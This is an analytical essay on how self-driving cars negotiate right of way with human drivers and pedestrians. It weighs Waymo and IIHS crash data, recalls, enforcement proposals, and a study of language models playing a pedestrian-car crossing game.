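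*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that some people feel less obliged to be fair to machines. It compared players of online money games in the United States and Japan. In one game, the first player could trust the second with a sum that would grow. The second player could share the gain, leaving each with 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. American second players shared with 75% of humans but only 34% of artificial agents. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

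American players didn't expect the machines to be less cooperative than people, but they felt little guilt about exploiting them, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Japanese players averaged 2.5. The American result suggests that many people may not extend their social norms to a car with nobody in the driving seat, and the Japanese result suggests that this depends on where they live. But a robotaxi often has a passenger, and a driver who would happily cheat a computer may feel worse about delaying a person.

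We can reasonably expect some people to take advantage of cautious cars, but the evidence doesn't show that they do it often enough to stop traffic. Broaddus and colleagues mention that Waymo reports 400,000 trips a week in six metropolitan areas, which would be difficult if everyone stepped in front of its cars. But Millard-Ball was writing about cities where most cars drive themselves, and none exist yet. A better test would be to count how often pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars on the same streets, and to repeat the count every year.

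### Displays that announce what the car will do

Some of the trouble between self-driving cars and people comes from misunderstanding, which a display on the outside of the car might reduce. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, from December 2025, lists attention, gestures, flashing headlights and eye contact as the signals pedestrians look for from a human driver. They also watch the car's speed. Without a driver, only the speed and the headlights remain. A light or a short message could tell pedestrians that the car is stopping or about to move off.

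A display might have helped the family that stepped out just as a waiting self-driving car set off. If the car had stopped to let them cross, the display could have shown that at once, and it could have warned them before the car moved. But if the car's software hadn't yet selected a plan, the display would have had nothing useful to show.

A display also has to explain why the car is slowing. From the kerb, a car slowing for traffic ahead can look like one slowing to let people cross, but it may speed up again when the traffic clears. If people treat any signal as permission to cross, a display could make this situation worse. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested 30 people in virtual reality with a car that slowed for either reason and signalled with flashing headlights or a slowly pulsing band of light. They measured how often people crossed,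 how soon they set off and how often the car hit them.

Testing displays at safe, low speeds can also make them seem easier to read than they are. In another 2024 experiment, *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, the car approached at about 4 mph (6 km/h) and switched on its display 40 metres away. People had about 22 seconds to read it before the car reached them, compared with less than 5 seconds if the car had been travelling at 30 km/h.

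That experiment also compared a lone participant with one who had two other pedestrians nearby, because several people may read the same message. Suppose a self-driving car stops for a woman at the near kerb and shows "Please cross". A man on the far side reads it too and steps out in front of a human driver in the next lane, who hasn't stopped. "Stopping" would be safer, because it describes only what the car is doing and is true for everyone who sees it. But the man might still take it to mean the whole road is clear.

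People can also rely too much on a display that usually works. If a light has correctly signalled a stop a hundred times, a pedestrian may watch the light and no longer check whether the car is slowing. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* raises a similar concern that people who assume the car will always stop may cross without clear signs that it is yielding.

Displays do little to stop people exploiting self-driving cars, and could make it easier. A light showing that the car is driving itself and has seen her gives the pedestrian in the crossing game the reassurance she needs to step out. Jack Weast of Intel told Semiconductor Engineering in 2018 that self-driving cars were already a target because people could recognise them and knew that they drove conservatively. He wanted them to drive so much like people that a passenger couldn't tell the difference. Most proposed displays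 would conflict with his advice because they would make it obvious that nobody is driving.

### Separate lanes, roads and times

Keeping self-driving cars away from everyone else would avoid both misunderstanding and exploitation. In an article for Warwick Business School, Chater suggested giving the cars their own roads and lanes. These could expand gradually until every vehicle drives itself, and the result would resemble a tram system without rails. He thought mixing self-driving cars with human drivers on complicated streets seemed too difficult and dangerous.

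Robotaxis have since spread on ordinary streets, so a service can run without separation, though separation could still improve it. On a long road with few crossings, a separate lane would stop most cut-ins and let the cars in it follow each other predictably.

But a separate lane takes space from other traffic. If robotaxis make up 5% of the vehicles on a road with two lanes in each direction, giving them one lane in each direction would leave the other 95% with half the space. This would be hard to justify until there were many more robotaxis, unless buses could share the lane. Robotaxis would also have to leave the lane to drop passengers at a shop or their own front door, where there are other cars and people on foot. Chater argues for separation but does not report a trial of it, and the argument is weakest for the narrow, crowded streets where negotiation matters most.

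A traffic light separates road users by time instead of by lane. It sets the order at a junction before anyone arrives, so a city could replace stop signs with lights at junctions where self-driving cars often get stuck. Lights cost money and add waiting at quiet times, and the San Francisco blackout shows that cars still need a way to cope when the signals fail. Lights at junctions also don't help with people who step out between them.

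Millard-Ball describes how cities might separate pedestrians from traffic by removing crosswalks, putting up barriers along the pavement and punishing jaywalking (crossing where the law forbids it) more strictly. Traffic would keep moving, but people on foot would have to walk further. Alternatively, he writes, cities could make streets more suitable for walking, with robotaxis dropping passengers at the edge of busy districts. Scientific American describes a third outcome from his article, in which people keep driving themselves because a car that always yields is too slow.

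Fences inconvenience pedestrians to solve a problem that the cars introduced, while drop-offs at the edge of the centre make passengers walk. Drop-offs seem fairer where many people are on foot and few arrive by car, though they would need exceptions for passengers who cannot walk far.

### Recording offenders for the police

Self-driving cars already record their surroundings, so a company could send the police a video whenever someone forces one of its cars to brake. Templeton prefers this to his more drastic ideas. He argues that if self-driving cars always gave way, antisocial drivers could treat them as though they weren't there, which would slow everyone down. People who cut in front of a human driver have to leave some margin because humans occasionally react late, but they wouldn't need to leave any for a self-driving car.

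In principle, very little enforcement would be enough to deter people. A driver who values her time at $30 an hour gains about 8 cents by saving 10 seconds. A $100 fine outweighs this if she expects to pay it more than once in 1,200 attempts. One of Templeton's readers suggests putting plain-clothes police in one robotaxi in a thousand and fining offenders $10,000, which averages $10 per offence. Both calculations assume that people know the odds and respond to them, which may not be true of drivers who already risk a speeding ticket to save a minute.

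Prosecuting people could be harder than recording them. Another comment under Templeton's post points out that a number plate doesn't prove who was driving, and that a competent lawyer can often defeat a traffic ticket based only on someone else's video. Some places have passed special laws to allow red-light cameras, while others have banned them. The police could instead use reports to find repeat offenders and catch them in the act. They could also send first-time offenders a letter with a photograph, perhaps at the company's expense.

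Privacy is a more serious objection. To catch a few offenders, the company would keep video of everyone who passes its cars, and it would choose which videos to send. A police force could reduce this power by setting the criteria itself and requiring companies to quickly delete videos that don't meet them. The problem is worse for pedestrians because they have no number plates. Identifying them would probably require facial recognition, which is a lot of surveillance to prevent an 8-second delay.

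Many pedestrians would also be doing nothing wrong. A reader of the Semiconductor Engineering article objects to describing people who step in front of a car that will stop as bullies. He argues that people once crossed wherever they pleased, and that carmakers popularised the idea of jaywalking to change their behaviour. At crosswalks where pedestrians have the right of way, a car that reliably stops gives them the priority they already have by law. Fines could reasonably apply only to people who force a car to brake when it has priority.

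Templeton's drastic idea is to let a self-driving car occasionally hit the car of a driver who keeps cutting in. The crash would be random, gentle and the other driver's fault. In the comments he suggests that the self-driving car might fail to stop one time in 200, since people give human drivers who don't stop in time the benefit of the doubt. His proposal covers only drivers, and he leaves pedestrians to the police.

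Templeton's proposal would probably deter drivers from cutting in. If a crash costs the offender $3,000, a one-in-200 risk of crashing averages $15 per cut-in. But a $150 fine for one offender in ten also averages $15, without endangering a child in the back seat. Readers replied that deliberately failing to brake would be a crime and that some people cut in by mistake. Failing to brake would also break the RSS rule that a car must avoid an accident when it can do so without causing another. Templeton is right that antisocial drivers shouldn't be able to count on gaining from a self-driving car's caution, but a penalty can take away that gain while the car still brakes.

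Soni and Fox suggest a milder deterrent. Their vehicle sometimes keeps going, and they think the discomfort of a near miss could make people yield without actual collisions. This might suit a slow delivery robot on a wide path. On a road, the same near miss would frighten an old man who misjudged the distance as much as someone deliberately testing the car.

Any penalty has a similar problem with honest mistakes. A video from the four-way stop would show that the human driver rolled forward out of turn, but not whether she was being pushy or believed she had arrived first. A fine might deter a pushy driver next time, but it would do little to prevent an honest mistake. In either case, the car has to deal with her long before she receives the fine.

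## Does too much caution cause crashes?

Supporters of caution can accept that a hesitant car annoys people. They disagree with supporters of negotiation mainly about whether it also injures them.

The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans* describes a driver stuck at a junction behind a Waymo that had a green light but would not push through the pedestrians crossing in front of it. The pedestrians seemed confident that it would wait, and it did. The driver was annoyed and lost some time, but nobody was in danger.

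Suppose two cars are waiting at a stop sign to turn right. The car in front starts to move, so the driver behind looks left for traffic and takes her foot off the brake. If the car in front stops again, she runs into it. A car that stops in a fast lane can do more harm, because everyone behind it has to brake or swerve. The law usually blames the driver behind for not leaving enough room, but the crash can still cause neck injuries.

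### Seventy-eight Waymo crashes

American companies have to report crashes involving their self-driving cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers the reports that Waymo submitted between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026. It includes the 78 crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

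| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo, but others crashed near it | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Of the 48 Waymos that other vehicles hit from behind, 24 were stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, 13 were moving, and 6 were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Four had stopped for a passenger, and one was in a line of stopped cars that a speeding driver hit.

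The 24 crashes at signs and lights are weak evidence against caution. Any law-abiding driver stops at a red light, and a driver looking at a phone would have hit any car stopped there. But a full stop at a stop sign may surprise the driver behind, because so many people roll through. The review counts signs and lights together, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

In the remaining 19 crashes, the Waymo was moving or yielding, so hesitation is a more plausible cause. But some of these Waymos were probably yielding to people who had the right of way. Understanding AI suspects phantom braking (braking for something that isn't there) in two of the rear-end crashes. One Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. The other started to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights, and Waymo didn't explain why.

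One of the unclear cases is a better example of yielding that ended in a crash. In Palo Alto in December, a Waymo turning right stopped in the crosswalk to let a cyclist go first. The cyclist, who was crossing against a red light, rode into the side of the car and went to hospital with minor injuries. He might have passed behind the car if it had kept moving. In Phoenix the same month, a Waymo braked for a dog that had run into the road, as many human drivers would have, and changed lanes. Another vehicle hit it from behind.

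Understanding AI concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. The main possible exception is the collision with a child in Santa Monica in January. The car was travelling at 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit, and braked to 6 mph before it hit the child. But it was just outside a 15 mph school zone at drop-off time, when a careful driver might have gone more slowly.

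This review is useful, but it cannot show how dangerous hesitation is, because it starts from crashes and relies on reports Waymo wrote. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fleet brakes a million times for good reason and is hit by other drivers 50 of those times. It also brakes 10,000 times needlessly and is hit 5 times. Needless braking then accounts for only 5 of the 55 crashes, but each instance is ten times as likely to lead to a crash as necessary braking. Calculating that risk requires knowing how often the fleet brakes with and without good reason, which crash reports can't show.

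The review also doesn't compare self-driving cars with human drivers. If a company prevented every crash except rear-end ones, they would make up 100% of its crashes, even if its cars never braked without a reason.

### The stop on US 101

The most dramatic of the 78 crashes left the Waymo undamaged. On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent the car onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding AI, Waymo was testing freeway driving but had not yet approved this car for it.

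According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car then stopped at the stop sign at the end of the on-ramp, drove about 30 metres along the right-hand lane and stopped again, at a place with no shoulder. Two buses and two cars came down the ramp and passed it safely. When it had been stopped there for 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV came down the ramp, moved left to get round it and hit the side of a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup swerved, broke through the barrier and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

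The SUV's driver made the immediate mistake, since four drivers before her had managed the same manoeuvre. But it was difficult, because she had to go from a stop sign into a fast lane, in the rain, within a few car lengths. A new vehicle had to attempt this about every half minute while the Waymo stayed there, so somebody was likely to get it wrong eventually.

According to Understanding AI, the car had left the conditions it was approved for and stopped, as a technical fallback requires. But Waymo's form lists the car as within its operational design domain. Perhaps the form refers to the software, which Waymo was already testing on freeways, rather than to this particular car. Either way, the car had reached a minimal risk condition in a place where stopping created a serious risk to other people.

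According to the critique from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, a stop in the lane would be acceptable if the surroundings ruled out anything better. There was no shoulder, but the Waymo could have kept driving, as it did after the collision, when its passenger got out and it continued along US 101 with its automated system engaged. A human driver who took the wrong ramp would have continued to the next exit, and that was probably the safest option for the Waymo too.

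Other stops have blocked roads without causing a crash. In early March 2026, a Waymo passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that construction had forced the car to the edge of its service area. The car braked hard and stood diagonally across a freeway on-ramp for 45 minutes, while several cars swerved around it. Zoox treated a similar hazard as a safety defect in December 2025. Its cars sometimes crossed the lane line near junctions and could stop in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes the danger as an oncoming road user failing to notice the car or react to it.

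Programming cars to clear the lane whenever they can would not solve the problem. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Two years later in Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted the car off. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was and the Waymo should have moved, and each would have had to detect the person under it to respond correctly.

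### What Waymo compares itself with

These cases come from a fleet with a very good overall record. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes through March 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same 220.6 million miles, or 0.71 per million miles instead of 3.91. It calculates a 94% reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

Waymo's own researchers computed the human benchmark and published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. They start with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymos drive most, because crashes are more common in busy districts.

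The last step in the comparison raises the human crash rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower.

Waymo also compares crashes by type. These are the injury crashes through March 2026:

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
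|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| Front to rear | 139 | 73 | −48% |

The figure for junctions supports the case for caution. Junctions are where road users most often have to settle who goes first, and Waymo's cars have almost eliminated injury crashes with other vehicles there.

Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's, mainly because its other injury crashes have become so rare.

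Even this comparison may make Waymo look better on hesitation than it is. The benchmark counts both cars in a two-car rear-end crash, the one in front and the one behind. If half of its 139 vehicles were in front, human drivers would have been hit from behind about 70 times. Understanding AI's review suggests that Waymos hardly ever run into the car ahead, so nearly all of Waymo's 73 were probably in front. On this rough calculation, other drivers hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars.

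For crashes that set off an airbag, where Waymo makes no correction for unreported crashes, the same calculation gives 28 for Waymo and 24 for human drivers. If we drop the correction for injury crashes too, it gives 73 for Waymo and about 47 for human drivers. So Waymo's cars seem to have almost stopped hitting the car in front, but there is no sign that driving carefully protects them from the car behind. They may be somewhat more likely to be hit from behind, depending on how many human rear-end injuries go unreported. Taxis also stop more often than private cars, which would raise Waymo's figure even if its cars never hesitated.

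These figures include crashes in which another car hits a stationary Waymo from behind. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, which makes the comparison fair because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. This rule excludes the US 101 crash, which would be left out anyway because it happened on a freeway. The figures also don't include the ambulance that a Waymo delayed during the San Francisco blackout, because there was no collision.

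### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers took the crash reports that self-driving companies had sent to NHTSA and removed hundreds of duplicates, incidents off public roads, and incidents where the automation was switched off. They judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They always counted crashes that set off an airbag, but usually excluded those in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Only 22% met this standard, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

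Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own 82%, although IIHS used a different method. IIHS still relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily.

In the IIHS study, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at about 90%. The two studies cover different years and IIHS includes less severe crashes, so they don't directly contradict each other. But people who drive in San Francisco may see many minor collisions involving Waymo cars even if the company has prevented most serious ones, as it says.

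IIHS's announcement gives separate figures for injury crashes and single-vehicle crashes, but not for rear-end crashes. The study's data also end before Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025. The study therefore supports the claim that Waymo is safer overall, but provides little evidence on whether hesitation causes crashes.

### When the car is too sure

A car that hesitates less has to rely more on its predictions, and wrong predictions can also cause crashes. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars was moving around some sandbags as a bus approached. *Autonomous cars aren't perfect, but how safe must they be?* (Krisher and Pritchard, 2016) reports that the software predicted the bus would yield, and the human test driver assumed the same. The bus kept going, and the car hit its side at low speed. The mistake was an ordinary one, since the test driver made it too. Google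 accepted part of the blame for the first time and updated the software.

In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car whose driver had stopped to let it pass. The car had been creeping towards the road from the side. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would pull out, so it slowed down and steered to the right. When the car stopped instead, the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. The robotaxi was empty, and no one was injured.

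NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which Zoox submitted, confirms that the problem was an "inaccurately confident prediction" about vehicles that creep out of a driveway and then stop. Zoox found that the fault arose only above 40 mph. It kept its driverless cars off faster roads in Las Vegas until it had updated the software on all 270 vehicles, nine days after the crash.

The Zoox car slowed down and tried to make room for a driver who was trying to make room for it, so it was not too assertive. Google's car predicted that the other vehicle would yield and Zoox's predicted that it would go, but both relied on a guess they could not correct in time.

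Speed makes a large difference here. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only about a metre from walking pace. The Zoox recall is therefore a good reason not to rely on guesses about other people's intentions at 40 mph, but it is little reason to avoid inching forward at a four-way stop.

### Would a less hesitant car be safer?

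Based on Waymo's figures, its cars would have about 70 injury crashes over 100 million miles, and human drivers would have about 390. Even if hesitation caused all 19 crashes in which somebody ran into the back of a moving or yielding Waymo, which is surely an overestimate, the cars would still have prevented roughly 320 injury crashes. Anyone choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver therefore has little reason to worry about hesitation.

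Waymo's engineers have a different choice, between the present car and one that hesitates less. The 82% figure doesn't help them much, because it compares Waymos with human drivers. The Autopian suggests that Waymos crash less because they have better sensors, never get tired and drive timidly, and the comparison can't show how much each one matters. If the sensors and constant attention explain most of the difference, a bolder Waymo might be just as safe at junctions and get hit from behind less often. The 19 crashes are about a quarter of the 78, so even a modest improvement could be worthwhile.

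Needless braking can lead to a crash. In recall papers sent to NHTSA, Zoox described an April 2024 case in Las Vegas in which one of its test vehicles braked "unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist riding alongside. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of the vehicle. Zoox had the vehicle's logs, so it could check what the car had braked for and whether it needed to brake that hard.

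Companies could do the same for every rear-end crash and publish the results. They would need to report how hard the car braked in the last few seconds, what it was responding to, and whether that object was really there. They would also need to count similar stops in which nobody hit the car, which are the missing million and 10,000 in the earlier example. For human drivers, researchers would have to separate the car in front from the car behind, which many police reports should allow. Somebody should also record crashes between other vehicles near a stationary self-driving car, even when nothing touches it.

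If hesitation was causing many rear-end crashes, Waymo's shift to more assertive driving should have made them less common per mile as the new software spread. Waymo had 57 rear-end injury crashes in its first 170.7 million miles, or 0.33 per million. In the next edition of its figures, the additional 50 million or so miles had 16 such crashes, or 0.32 per million.

The figures show no visible change, but they are a poor test. The new software was already on the road for part of the earlier period, and the later edition adds Atlanta, including some older miles. With only 16 crashes, chance could easily hide a real drop of a third. Waymo knows which software each car was running on each trip, so it could make the comparison properly, street by street.

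## Can the norms be written down or learned?

Engineers could easily make a self-driving car less hesitant by shortening the time it waits before it moves, but it is harder to make the car move only when the people around it expect it to. Engineers can try to write those expectations down as rules, or train the car's software on recordings of human drivers and hope it learns them.

### Why the list of rules keeps growing

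In his article for Warwick Business School, Chater notes that a driver who flashes her headlights may be telling someone to go first, greeting a friend, warning of danger, pointing out a fault with another car or complaining about how someone is driving. An engineer could write the rule "a flash means go", which would work better in some countries than in others, but the car would then pull out in front of a driver who was flashing to warn it.

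Chater sees no apparent limit to the number of contexts, so a list with a separate rule for each one would never be complete. Even rain adds contexts, because people carry umbrellas and someone has to decide what a pedestrian means by waving one.

The right response also depends on what has just happened. Suppose a human driver at the four-way stop rolls forward half a metre. If nobody has moved yet, she is claiming the right to go first. If the self-driving car has just stopped to let her go, she is accepting. If she has already stopped for the car, she may only have eased her foot off the brake. A rule for responding to her movement therefore has to take the last few seconds into account. If each vehicle can speed up, slow down or keep its speed every half second, the two can produce about 43 million sequences (9⁸) in four seconds. Most of the differences between these sequences don't matter,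 but engineers have to work out which ones do.

Traffic law may not be a complete list of the norms drivers follow. Under New York's driver's manual, when two cars reach a junction at right angles at the same time, the one on the right has priority. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Cornell University, asked 50 New York City drivers how they decide whether to yield. Only four mentioned the rule about the right, while 46 mentioned who arrived first, 36 where the other car was turning, and 30 its speed.

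Most of these drivers thought that a car going straight has priority over one turning left, whatever direction each comes from. They were probably overextending a real rule, that a driver turning left must give way to oncoming traffic. The question was about what matters most to them, so some of the other 46 may still know that traffic from the right has priority. Even so, a self-driving car that arrives from the right and turns left may have legal priority over a driver who believes it doesn't.

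A company that wrote down New York's driving habits would also have to start again in Pittsburgh, where oncoming drivers may expect to let the first car turning left go ahead of them.

### What recordings of drivers teach

Software can learn from recordings of many encounters what drivers did next in each, without anyone having to list the norms. In Bicchieri's terms, this gives the car empirical expectations (about what people do) but not normative ones (about what people think one ought to do).

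Suppose six in ten drivers roll through a quiet stop sign. Software trained on recordings of them to act in the same proportions will roll through 60% of the time. Software that always picks the most common action will roll through every time, which makes it worse than the drivers it learned from. Many of those drivers would disapprove if they saw someone else do it, but the recordings don't show that.

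Engineers could delete the bad examples first, but someone would have to decide which ones are bad. Judging whether a driver obeyed a stop sign is easy, because the law defines a stop. Judging a driver who goes slightly before her turn at a four-way stop is much harder, because the recording shows the same movement whether she was being rude or had noticed that everyone else was waiting and saved them some time.

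Recordings also contain few examples of unusual situations. Chater suspected that machine learning would need more data on traffic negotiation than anyone could easily collect. He was writing before robotaxis were common, and Waymo's cars now drive about four million miles a week. If a situation comes up once every two million miles, the fleet encounters it about 100 times a year. That may be enough to learn from if somebody recognises the cases as examples of the same situation, but until then the cars have to handle it without having learned how.

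### The officer behind the traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo reached a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account of Waymo's recall filing comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

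TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian report on the same documents, points out that a human driver keeps following an officer's directions even when a big truck passes between them, because she knows the officer is still there and still wants her to wait. The Waymo behaved as though the instruction applied only while its cameras could see the officer.

Waymo filed the recall on 19 November. It covers the whole driverless fleet, which has 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company had started sending out new software in mid-September, about four months after the crash. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies attributes part of the paperwork delay to discussions between Waymo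 and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

After the crash, it is easy to say that an instruction should stay in force when the person who gave it disappears from view. It is harder to decide when the instruction ends. The officer may wave the car on, but she may also finish her work and walk away without looking at it again. If the instruction lasts until she cancels it, the car will sit at an empty junction. If it expires after ten seconds, a slow line of trucks could cause the same crash again. A human driver would look for other signs, such as whether the traffic lights are working again or the cars alongside have started to move.

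Waymo's cars have had trouble even with an instruction whose end is easy to see. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report mentions that Waymo had designed the system to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. Perhaps trying not to delay buses interfered with a stricter duty to the children getting off them.

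In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymos that may have the same problem. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy. The school bus rule is among the clearest on the road, so this is discouraging for the approach of adding norms one at a time.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On the day Waymo finished its update, one of its cars misread a different kind of police instruction. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on northbound Interstate 280, near San Francisco, while crews cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a driverless Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and then pausing. Officers drove into the gap to block the car, and it moved back into line.

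In what Californians call a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers meeting one soon after he moved to California, before he knew what it was. He was confused, but he guessed that a police officer swerving in front of him with the lights on didn't want to be overtaken, so he slowed down and stayed behind.

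Hogan did not know the rule, but he worked out what the police were trying to do and therefore what they would want from him. A rule about hand signals would not have helped the Waymo, because nobody gave a hand signal. A rule against driving round vehicles with flashing lights would often be wrong. If a delivery van with its hazard lights on is blocking half the street, a car that waits behind it indefinitely will hold up traffic.

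The Waymo eventually gave up, and Hogan thinks it would probably have avoided hitting anything. He worries about people further ahead, such as workers clearing debris on foot, who may believe the road is closed when a car has slipped past the police.

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns a similar failure, in which its cars entered freeway lanes that people had closed. The company has no remedy yet. After California barred it from the state's freeways, it stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States. A company can keep its cars off freeways because it knows where the freeways are, but it can't plan routes around police officers, who may step into any junction after a crash or a power cut.

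### Three principles from a crossing game

Hogan handled a traffic break without ever having heard of one, so people may rely on a few general principles rather than a separate rule for each situation. If so, engineers could write down those principles.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such principles at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*. They had 96 people play a computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car. The pedestrian and car approached the same point at right angles, and players could change only their speed. The experiment produced 3,456 games between two humans, each about six seconds long, and no player knew who the other was.

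Both players started with 50 points. Speeding up or slowing down used up about 17 points a second until the 50 ran out. Whoever crossed first gained 50 points. In a collision, both lost all their points, then the car's player lost another 100 and the pedestrian's player another 150.

Suppose the car speeds up for 0.6 seconds and crosses first while the pedestrian keeps a steady pace. The car finishes with 90 points and the pedestrian with 50, for a total of 140. If both speed up for a second and the pedestrian then has to brake for another second, the car finishes with about 83 and the pedestrian with about 17, for a total of 100. A collision gives a total of −250. The pair therefore does best by settling the order early, and the total is the same whoever goes first.

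Yang and colleagues compared the games with the highest totals to the rest and found that they differed in three ways. In the best games, the outcome soon became predictable. A neural network trained on the games estimated, moment by moment, the probability that the pedestrian would go first, that the car would, or that they would collide. The researchers measured the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

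h = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

h is about 1.58 if all three outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.52 if their probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%. The researchers added up h over each game, and a total of 5.27 roughly separated the best games from the others.

The players in the best games also took complementary roles. The researchers used both players' speeds to estimate each one's social value orientation, an angle that runs from 0° for a selfish player to 90° for an altruistic one. The two angles added up to about 90° when one player pressed on and the other held back, less when both pressed on, and more when both held back.

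Finally, the players usually yielded to whoever started closer or faster. The car also tended to go first from an even start, which the researchers attributed to the pedestrian's larger penalty.

Two players at 45° also add up to 90° on the second measure, but neither has a reason to go first. The third principle can break this tie. When copies of the same program played each other, the versions without the third principle consistently scored lower. Identical programs can take different roles only if their situations differ in some way, which would also be true of two Waymos that meet at a junction.

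But the third principle is also the most troubling. The researchers told their programs that the car should be somewhat more assertive because it had less to lose in a collision. On a real street, a car that followed this principle would drive more boldly towards people because they are easier to hurt. Pedestrians do give way to cars for this reason, as Millard-Ball observed. The researchers took what they found people doing and wrote it down as a norm, though few pedestrians would say they should have to give way.

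### Too bold, too timid

The Tsinghua team then tested five small language models on the game, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models were too slow to play live, so each took over one player for two seconds at 6,924 points in the recorded games, while the other player followed the recording. A neural network estimated how likely the new moves were to lead to a collision, and how likely the model was to cross first.

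When the models had only a description of the game, three made a collision more likely than human players did and crossed first no more often. A fourth crossed first more often but also took more risks. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but crossed first less often.

Telling the models to work out the other player's intentions before acting made little difference. An instruction to fear a collision more than they wanted to get across cut the risk of collision, but it made the models too cautious, and they crossed first significantly less often than people.

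When prompted with the three principles, three of the models had a lower estimated risk of collision than people and still crossed first about as often. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the principles, because the prompt that contained them also included running measurements of the entropy and the two angles, which the other prompts left out. The same kind of network that supplied the entropy was also used to evaluate the results.

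A live test gives better evidence. The researchers trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each set of instructions. They then had 24 new people play against these networks without knowing that every opponent was a program. The paper mostly reports the results as percentages, but it also lists the human players' scores, and together they give these approximate averages per game:

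| Opponent | Opponent's points | Person's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with only a description of the game | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Program told to work out intentions first | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Program told to fear collisions | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Program with the three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Another person (earlier experiment) | 41 | 41 | 83 |

The program with the three principles achieved nearly four times the total of the program with only the description, and 43% more than pairs of people did. Its partners scored more than it did, so it didn't win at their expense.

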